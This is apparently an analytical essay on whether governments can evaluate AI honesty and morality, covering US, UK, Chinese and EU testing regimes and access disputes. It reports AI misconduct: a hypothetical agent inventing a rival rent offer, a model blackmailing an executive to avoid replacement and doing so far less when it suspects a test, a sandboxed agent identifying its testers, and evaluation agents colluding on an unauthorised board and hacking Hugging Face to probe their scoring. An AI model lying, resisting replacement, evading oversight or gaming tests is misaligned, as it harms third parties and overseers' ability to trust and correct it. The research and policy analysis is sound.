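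Short test windows make all of this worse. According to Diario TI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Four days were enough for 12 runs of about 15 hours each, because the institute could do them in parallel, but they leave little time to read the transcripts, notice an odd result and design a second experiment to explain it. A short window works well for running an existing test, such as Zero Energy, but much less well for finding kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, which the institute calls an urgent and unsolved problem.

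### Safer tests may be easier to recognise

Testing is also limited by the risk of harming people who never agreed to take part, as the July incident showed. Testers can cut the connection to the outside world, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, or have a simulator answer in place of real websites. Both precautions protect outsiders but remove details that make a test convincing, and a model that detects what is missing may behave differently.

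Isolation doesn't keep the tester's identity secret either. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. According to UK AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

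## Whether a government laboratory can evaluate an AI's morality

UK AISI could count an attack on an out-of-scope target as a violation because its instructions listed what was in scope. There is no agreed list like that for morality. To judge whether an AI would act morally, a state has to choose norms, measure whether the system follows them, and predict whether it would still follow them outside the test. It also needs the authority to act on the result. A laboratory can get better at measurement and prediction, which are mostly technical problems, but choosing and enforcing norms are political, and scientific skill doesn't give a laboratory the right to do either.

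Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to get her rent reduced. Before writing to the landlord, the agent looks for other premises and finds none she can afford. It could still tell the landlord that she has a cheaper offer elsewhere. The lie would probably work, and the owner hasn't said whether the agent may lie.

### Choosing the norms

The lie might even be right by the standard in Hibbard's 2003 draft, human happiness, since it would please the owner and cost the landlord little. American law is stricter. In 1952 the highest court of Massachusetts held that a landlord could be sued for inventing a rival offer to make a tenant pay much more. But the law allows some bluffing. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers ordinarily don't treat a statement about what a client would accept as a statement of material fact. A human negotiator could therefore say that the café owner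 won't pay more than $3,000 a month when she would.

The developer may have its own rule. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but not represent that side's interests. Inventing an offer clearly breaks that rule, and bluffing about the owner's limit probably does too. The owner might reasonably complain that a human agent would have bluffed for her.

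A laboratory can help set moral standards for AI by finding cases where two standards disagree, or by showing lawmakers what a vague phrase would permit. It can't settle, for example, how much honesty an AI agent acting for a tenant owes the landlord, because tenants and landlords have opposing interests in the answer and both are entitled to a say.

In July 2025, the US government chose some norms for the AI it buys. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user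 asks for them or can easily see them.

The order names only one dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it says includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how much some of these concepts explain. A model that reported their debate accurately would satisfy the first principle, but an official might think it broke the second. At the signing, President Trump said that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Another president could still require "neutrality" but list different ideas as violations.

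Some of the order's complaints are easier to justify. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, which is a factual error that testers can count. According to the order, another model asserted that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a moral judgement that nearly every moral theory would reject.

The order doesn't lead to any government test, however. White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply it in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to request four things from a vendor: a policy on acceptable use, summary documents about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on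 political topics, but should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The order therefore sets a moral and political condition of purchase. It isn't a moral evaluation, because it doesn't require anyone in government to measure how a model behaves. Compliance with the second principle would also be difficult to measure from outside, since it depends on what the developers intended. A model may lean to one side because somebody intended it to or because its training data leaned that way, and its answers could be the same in both cases.

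### Measuring compliance

China has gone much further in turning required values into a test. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, covers chatbots and other services that generate content for the public and has been in force since November 2025. It supports the registration that Chinese regulators require of services able to influence public opinion. Its reference method has three tests of what the model writes.

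| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on risky subjects | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest range from copyright and privacy to unreliable medical information. The same standards committee, TC260, published an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's introduction to it notes that other countries widely recognise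 some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, and describes the guidelines on China's political system and history as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

To pass, a model has to give acceptable answers to some sensitive questions, including ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

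The sample is large enough to be precise. If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 88% to 92%. The pass mark's bigger weakness is that it counts every violation equally. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each risk to socialist core values and each kind of discrimination. In a bank of 2,000 with 50 questions on each of these, a model could fail every question in three categories, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, and lose only 7.5% (150 of 2,000). It would still pass if it did well on the rest.

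The standard also suggests that developers optimise a model on a bank of risky questions and then retest it. If those questions overlap with the ones in the final test, the pass rate partly measures how well the model remembers them.

Companies are the standard's main users, although regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, that officials of China's internet regulator were also testing companies' models with batches of questions. China's practice shows that a government can check a model's stated values at scale, against numerical criteria and by a deadline, without understanding its weights.

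This is a moral evaluation only in the sense that it checks a system against a rule. The rule against ethnic discrimination protects people, while the rule against harming the national image mainly protects the state from criticism, and a single pass rate combines the two. The test also looks at answers to questions, so an agent that gave polite, lawful answers could still lie to the café owner's landlord.

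Other Chinese benchmarks come closer to testing political knowledge. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval, which includes multiple-choice questions on "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject covering Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. A correct answer shows that a model knows what the Party teaches, but not that it agrees, since a well-read opponent of the Party would also do well on these questions.

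### CAISI's measure of political narratives

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models also included 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

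The underlying percentages are small. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5% for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. If each of the 190 questions is counted as a single yes-or-no result, the 95% intervals are roughly 3% to 9% for V3.1 in English, 8% to 18% for V3.1 in Chinese, and 1% to 6% for an American model at 2.5%. The difference in Chinese is therefore fairly convincing, but the difference in English could be mostly chance.

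CAISI defined the measure more exactly in November 2025, when it tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. For example, an answer that endorses one of the four talking points listed for a question scores 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had since expanded the set of questions.

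Testers can check some of the narratives against evidence, as when a model denies a well-documented event. Others concern disputed territory or the motives of governments, and for these the list of misleading statements reflects the views of the people who wrote it. CAISI also scored every model only on Chinese narratives, so an American model would have lost no points for repeating its own government's misleading claims. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a slightly broader design, comparing a DeepSeek model with an OpenAI model on questions derived from Chinese-language news, in three language versions and eleven subject areas. But it too looked only for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States.

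CAISI's test is best described as a test of political bias and, where the facts are clear, accuracy. Accuracy matters morally because a model that hides a massacre misleads its users. But the score doesn't measure how the model would treat the people it deals with. CAISI says its published May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capability, security and safeguards. Neither has a section on political narratives.

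### Measuring a lie

The café agent's lie should be easier to measure than ideology, because the testers know the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used a method that would suit this case. They asked a model neutral questions to establish what it treated as true, then pressured it to say something else. They counted a lie only when its answer under pressure contradicted what it treated as true, which separates lies from honest mistakes. Across 30 models, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

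A laboratory could build a few hundred negotiations in which the agent's own notes record that it found no other premises. If the agent then tells the landlord that it has a rival offer, it has lied. Emails that say something like "my client is considering her options" would be harder to grade, because the statement is literally true but meant to mislead. Two graders would sometimes disagree about these emails, and the laboratory should report how often.

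Suppose two graders read the same 200 emails, each marks 40% as deceptive, and they agree on 170, or 85%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.69 is decent. If kappa fell to 0.3 for the misleading but literally true emails, the laboratory would learn that its definition of deception was too vague to enforce. Better graders might not help, and someone would have to specify more precisely what the norm forbids.

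### From test results to a disposition

When people call someone honest, they usually mean that the person tells the truth in many situations, including ones where lying would benefit them. To call an AI honest in the same sense, a laboratory has to show that the AI's behaviour doesn't depend on details unrelated to honesty. Libert and colleagues reworded scenarios and found that AI behaviour often does depend on such details, and other studies have found similar instability.

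Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" whichever way round the question was put, while people did not. Such a model might tell one user not to report a colleague and another not to stay silent about the same colleague. The researchers traced the bias towards "no" to the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, so a developer may be able to reduce it.

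The language of a test also affects its result, as Kimi's scores show. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) put dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare to 19 models in more than 100 languages. They found that how closely a model's answers matched those of people around the world varied considerably from one language to another. A laboratory that tests only in English may therefore certify a model that behaves differently in Indonesian.

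The role a user gives a model can also change its answers to moral questions. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer a standard questionnaire about moral concerns while playing various characters. Within a family of models, the larger ones changed their answers more from character to character. This might only mean that larger models are better at playing characters. But businesses routinely assign characters to the agents they deploy, and an agent told to be a ruthless negotiator may write ruthless emails.

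All of these studies examine models' answers, but an agent's actions can differ from its answers. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. It covered 14,800 actions, 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The models' chosen actions did not always match their stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied a lot between models and situations.

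Choices between conflicting values seem to predict more about how a model will behave. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranked each model's values by its choices in dilemmas that set one value against another. The rankings helped predict risky choices in the same set of dilemmas and compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark. This is encouraging for a laboratory because it suggests that the choices reflect something fairly general. However, both the dilemmas and the benchmark used text, so the study doesn't show whether the rankings predict what a model does in real situations.

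An AI's values may affect the quality of its work. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike reported serious flaws in about 19% of the model's code in the ordinary case and 27% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to treat such subjects as dangerous. A questionnaire about political values would not have detected this difference.

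A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models from several developers controlled a fictional company's email, where they could find material to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The researchers couldn't assign these beliefs at random, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a government laboratory that saw only runs where the model said it was being tested would judge it far too favourably.

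A model may have a moral disposition even if its behaviour is unstable. People's behaviour also varies with their circumstances. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Few people would conclude that the hurried students had no morals. A sensible laboratory would report how a model's behaviour varies with circumstances instead of trying to describe its character with one number.

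For the café agent, suppose the laboratory finds that it invents a rival offer in 2% of negotiations under ordinary instructions, and in 40% when the user asks for a ruthless negotiator. If 5% of users ask for that, the overall rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%.

If 20% of users want ruthlessness, the overall rate is 9.6%, because the rate is 40% for those users and 2% for everyone else. A different share of such users would change the overall rate even if the model stayed the same. The laboratory can measure the rate for each group, but before release it has to guess what share of users will want ruthlessness.

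### Who may act on the answer

States sometimes judge people's character. In the United States, people applying to become lawyers have to show good moral character, and examiners check their records for crime, debt and dishonesty. The examiners rely on years of conduct, the law authorises them, and applicants can appeal to a court. Even so, New Mexico once refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination, partly because he had belonged to the Communist Party years earlier. The US Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1957.

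The most modest role for a government laboratory would be to check an AI against a standard set by someone else, either in law or in the developer's own published rules. A legal standard gets its authority from the legislature, while published rules rest on the developer's promise, and American consumer law already forbids companies to deceive customers about their products. For example, a laboratory could test whether Claude is honest with the other side in a negotiation without taking a view on whether it should be.

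The main problem with this role is that developers can write standards they are sure to pass. A company that published demanding rules would also fail more often than one that published vague ones, so testing might discourage clear rules. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to cover certain subjects, such as honesty towards third parties, but it would then be choosing some of the norms. And conforming to a bad law does not make an AI moral, as the Chinese standard shows.

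Critics of moral evaluation by the state expect it to become censorship. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the American order on neutrality will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. China has already extended its requirements from models' answers to their training data. Its standard bars companies from using a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". A state that controlled the values of a few widely used models could influence what hundreds of millions of people read.

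A good reply is that governments already punish fraud and unlawful discrimination without punishing opinions. The café agent's lie is an act against a particular person, and a laboratory can test for such lies without asking what the agent thinks of Marxism. The distinction between conduct and opinion is not always clear, since an agent that gives voters a false polling date is both expressing something and doing harm. But most of what agents do for customers is conduct, and a law could limit a laboratory to testing for conduct that is already illegal when people do it. That limit would rule out CAISI's political scoring as a basis for approval, and I don't think this would reduce safety.

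If government doesn't choose an AI's values, companies will. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. Few voters would choose to settle moral questions that way. People who favor leaving the choice to companies can answer that users are free to switch, that newspapers and universities can test models too, and that a mistake in a state standard would affect everyone, not just one company's customers. This argument works fairly well for a chatbot that people choose for themselves. It works badly for a landlord who has to deal with a café owner's AI agent, because the landlord didn't choose the agent and can't switch to another one.

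Others think that a laboratory can at most describe a system's values, because reasonable people disagree about what those values should be. It would publish how often the system lies, for whom and under what instructions, and let readers judge. Universities and rival laboratories could add their own descriptions. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, makes a compatible recommendation that governments and foundations fund centres for building sensitivity to human values into computer systems, and support as many approaches as possible instead of picking one.

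A laboratory that only describes an AI's behavior still makes a value judgment when it chooses what to measure. CAISI, for example, counted Chinese narratives but not American ones. People also agree on some moral questions. Hardly anyone would defend an agent that cheats pensioners out of their savings, and a laboratory that reported only how often it did so would look absurd. A laboratory could reasonably describe behavior by default and judge it where the law already settles the question.

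In the café case, the laboratory could report that inventing an offer may be illegal and that the agent does it in about 4% of negotiations. It could describe the agent's bluffs about the owner's limit without calling them right or wrong. A legislature would then have to decide whether 4% is too high, and whether the developer or the owner should pay for the landlord's loss. Without such a law, the developer can keep selling the agent even after the laboratory publishes its figures.

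## Access, secrecy and independence in government AI evaluation

A laboratory can publish how often the café agent lies only if the developer lets it test the agent and the government lets it publish the result. In the United States during 2026, more companies agreed to early testing, but the government's civilian testers stopped publishing what they found. Executive orders and bills document some of this, but much of the rest comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

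### Agreements with five developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with NIST's centre, now called CAISI, giving it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests. Axios reports that by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

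Meta builds frontier models but isn't among the five developers taking part, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as every major American frontier developer. No law requires Meta to join or the five to stay, and no law establishes the centre.

### A director who lasted four days

Collin Burns moved across the country and gave up his shares in Anthropic to become CAISI's director in April 2026, but he held the job for only four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, the Washington Post reported, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration was already in a dispute with the company. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian".

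Several news organisations report Burns's removal, but accounts of the motive rely on unnamed sources. A government could reasonably worry about a director who had just left one of the companies he would test, though Burns had partly addressed this by giving up his shares. Some officials thought the White House's feud with one of the companies under test explained his removal, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, the feud partly determined who would lead the government's testing.

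Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the main role in judging models' cyber abilities to the NSA. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out roughly this process:

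1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
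5. The government and the developer together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The framework sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking would fall outside it.

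The order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST's director a consulting role. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials thought this assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The framework was due by 1 August. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the industry the scheme covered.

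### The end of public reports

About a week after the order, the Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. They had also reportedly told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI continued to test models internally.

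The halt seems to have been only partial at first, because CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. CAISI's best-known reports of 2025 and 2026 all concern Chinese models, so the American public was already learning little from them about American models and could expect to learn even less after the halt.

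A nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the new testing framework. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House cyber office later said in a letter that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The news site saw the letter, so its report is better evidence than most accounts of the dispute.

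### Staff who report to the White House

On 12 October The Information, citing a White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House (relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The report also cited a senior Commerce Department official, who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

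On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The two stories support each other, but they could rely on the same source. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Some people see advantages in the arrangement. CAISI is a tiny office in the Commerce Department and easy to ignore, so working closely with the president's advisers could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. It might also get a decision faster if it found that a model was about to become dangerous.

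Critics worry that the White House could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. An informal line between the White House and the centre makes this harder to detect, because nobody has to record an instruction or explain why a report never appeared. No public example exists of the White House changing a test result, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether anyone altered its scientists' original findings.

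### Keeping the threshold secret

The best argument for a classified threshold is that a published one would help attackers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), a critic of the order accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A test may also use intelligence that the government can't reveal about real attacks.

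Publishing the tasks would also give developers a way to avoid government scrutiny. If a score above some limit brings scrutiny, a company has some reason to want a score just below it. The company could train a model to fail the published tasks without making the model much less dangerous.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't justify keeping everything else secret. Suppose the threshold for designation is success on half of all hacking tasks of some kind, and the NSA gives each model 40 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% should qualify, but about 21% of the time it will solve fewer than 20 tasks by chance. It would then not be designated, and nobody outside the government would know that the test was too short.

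The government could publish the number of tasks and the margin of error without revealing any test questions to an attacker. China's chatbot standard already includes pass marks and sample sizes. UK AISI reports how often each model takes over a simulated network and how much help the testers gave it.

Hickok mainly objects that the order provides for no outside check. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the GAO a role. She points out that drug and vehicle regulators work with some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that a court or journalist can eventually examine. Under the order, even the engineers who built a model may not learn its score if they lack security clearances.

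The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no other qualified body is in a position to catch a mistake. The order's wording is a little less clear, since it has the director determine the threshold and names no other official to apply it. But the NSA's record justifies the worry, because outside cryptographers had to point out the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG.

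Secrecy could also hide favouritism. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get the most capable models before their competitors. A bank or power company that the government turned down would have no published standard to appeal to.

### What voluntary access can and can't do

Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. It led to the discovery of two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent and to most of UK AISI's early results on Claude and GPT models. A company that chooses to cooperate may explain its system more freely than one compelled by law, which may hand over only what its lawyers say it must. Voluntary agreements also take months to negotiate, while laws can take years, and the government can change the agreements as models change.

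A laboratory that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid offending that company. A British case suggests that this problem is manageable. In September 2026 UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks, and six weeks later OpenAI still gave the institute an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only one case, and OpenAI might respond differently to a finding that threatened a launch.

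The Congressional Research Service says the American scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. Refusal to take part is the hardest of these to fix under a voluntary system, because it is most attractive to developers with the most to hide.

Participation can also be less voluntary than it looks. The same analysis notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that sees this happen to a competitor may join the testing programme to stay on good terms with the government. Hickok argues that the order lets the administration decide which companies win and lose. A law that imposed the same duty on every developer would at least limit this discretion.

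If reviewers can demand training data and weights, they will collect secrets from every company, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such a concentration of sensitive material could attract attackers. Inspecting the material on each developer's own machines would reduce this danger.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the mission of government testers is unclear when the largest companies are also being encouraged to test their models themselves or hire outsiders. If government testers have only a voluntary agreement, a company can limit their access or end the arrangement, just as it can with evaluators it hires.

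### How two failures came to light

Test results are only one source of evidence about safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company determined four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

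METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, examined what had happened and both published reports on 26 August, as did OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

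This explanation is far more useful to a safety reviewer than the bare fact of a break-in, because it gives the reviewer reason to check how a developer's scoring programs reward agents and whether supposedly separate agents can communicate. But OpenAI held the supporting records, so outsiders could study them only with the company's cooperation. The public waited more than six weeks after the attack for the outsiders' findings.

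The Associated Press describes CAISI as keeping a low profile on safety testing even as companies disclosed their models' roles in cyberattacks. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking new rules on containment.

In the second case, an AI system accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government received a report of the access on 10 September, at least ten weeks later and possibly more than fourteen. A government laboratory can't investigate an incident it hasn't heard about, and the delay also gives attackers or other agents time to use the same weakness.

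In both cases, governments depended on companies to recognise what had happened and disclose it. Better tests before release might have prevented one or both failures, but governments could not have used them to learn that a failure had occurred. Learning this requires a duty to report incidents by a deadline.

### Access in Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether it complies, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

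| Tester | Access | If a developer refuses | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, under Order 14409 | Voluntary | The order sets no penalty | Defense Department |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | No penalty | Commerce Department |
| UK AISI | Voluntary | No penalty | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory on request for models on the EU market | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

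The largest European fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, enough to make refusing a request for access expensive. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office will use this new power well. The power also does not let the office approve every model before sale, so a dangerous system could reach customers before an evaluation began.

The EU has stronger rules on incidents too. The AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept specific deadlines, such as sending a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under such a rule, a ten-week delay would miss the deadline only if the developer had known of its model's involvement for more than five days before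 reporting it.

UK AISI is not a regulator and can't require a company to provide a model, but it has tested leading models before release and published results their developers would have preferred to avoid. It also published a detailed account of its own accident in July.

That openness depends mostly on the British government's policy and the institute's habits. A future minister could tell the institute to stop publishing, as officials reportedly told CAISI. The EU's legal powers don't remove this danger, because the AI Office, like every other tester in the table, answers to politicians. It is part of the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment to Europe.

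### An assessor outside the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding independent assessors to the American process. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to this role, and government agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

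The proposal names four federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) with experience in AI and cybersecurity: one at MITRE, one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. As FFRDCs, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine, which gives them an advantage over commercial auditors.

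If a second assessor gave the model in the earlier example, with a true success rate of 55%, another 40 independent tasks, the chance that both tests would miss it would be about 4.5%, compared with 21% for one test. However, the chance that at least one test would wrongly flag a model with a true rate of 45% would rise from 32% to 53%. If the two tests disagreed, it would therefore be sensible to test more before deciding.

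The assessors would be independent of the companies but less independent of the state. All four centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking its own sponsor. Livermore or Los Alamos might be better in this respect, because they answer to the Energy Department. Neither arrangement would help if a developer refused to take part, and the public still couldn't see the findings if the assessors' reports stayed classified.

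### An evaluation programme in the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. The programme would cover any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers could not refuse to take part and, on request, would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the architecture and training. This is the closest any proposal comes to the design review that Hibbard wanted.

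The programme would offer classified tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and arrange outside assessments where feasible. It would check AI systems for dangerous abilities and for attempts to deceive their designers or escape their control. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The bill requires options that include nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

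A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the minimum is less than 2% of revenue. The fine would need to be much higher to deter a company that thought it would lose its lead by waiting.

The bill bans the release of a model whose developer hasn't participated or supplied the requested information, but it doesn't require the model to pass. A company that cooperated fully could apparently release a system even after a damning report. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill doesn't authorise the department to regulate developers. The *Review* still calls the result a de facto regulatory scheme, because of the duty to provide information and the penalty, and predicts that it will become real regulation.

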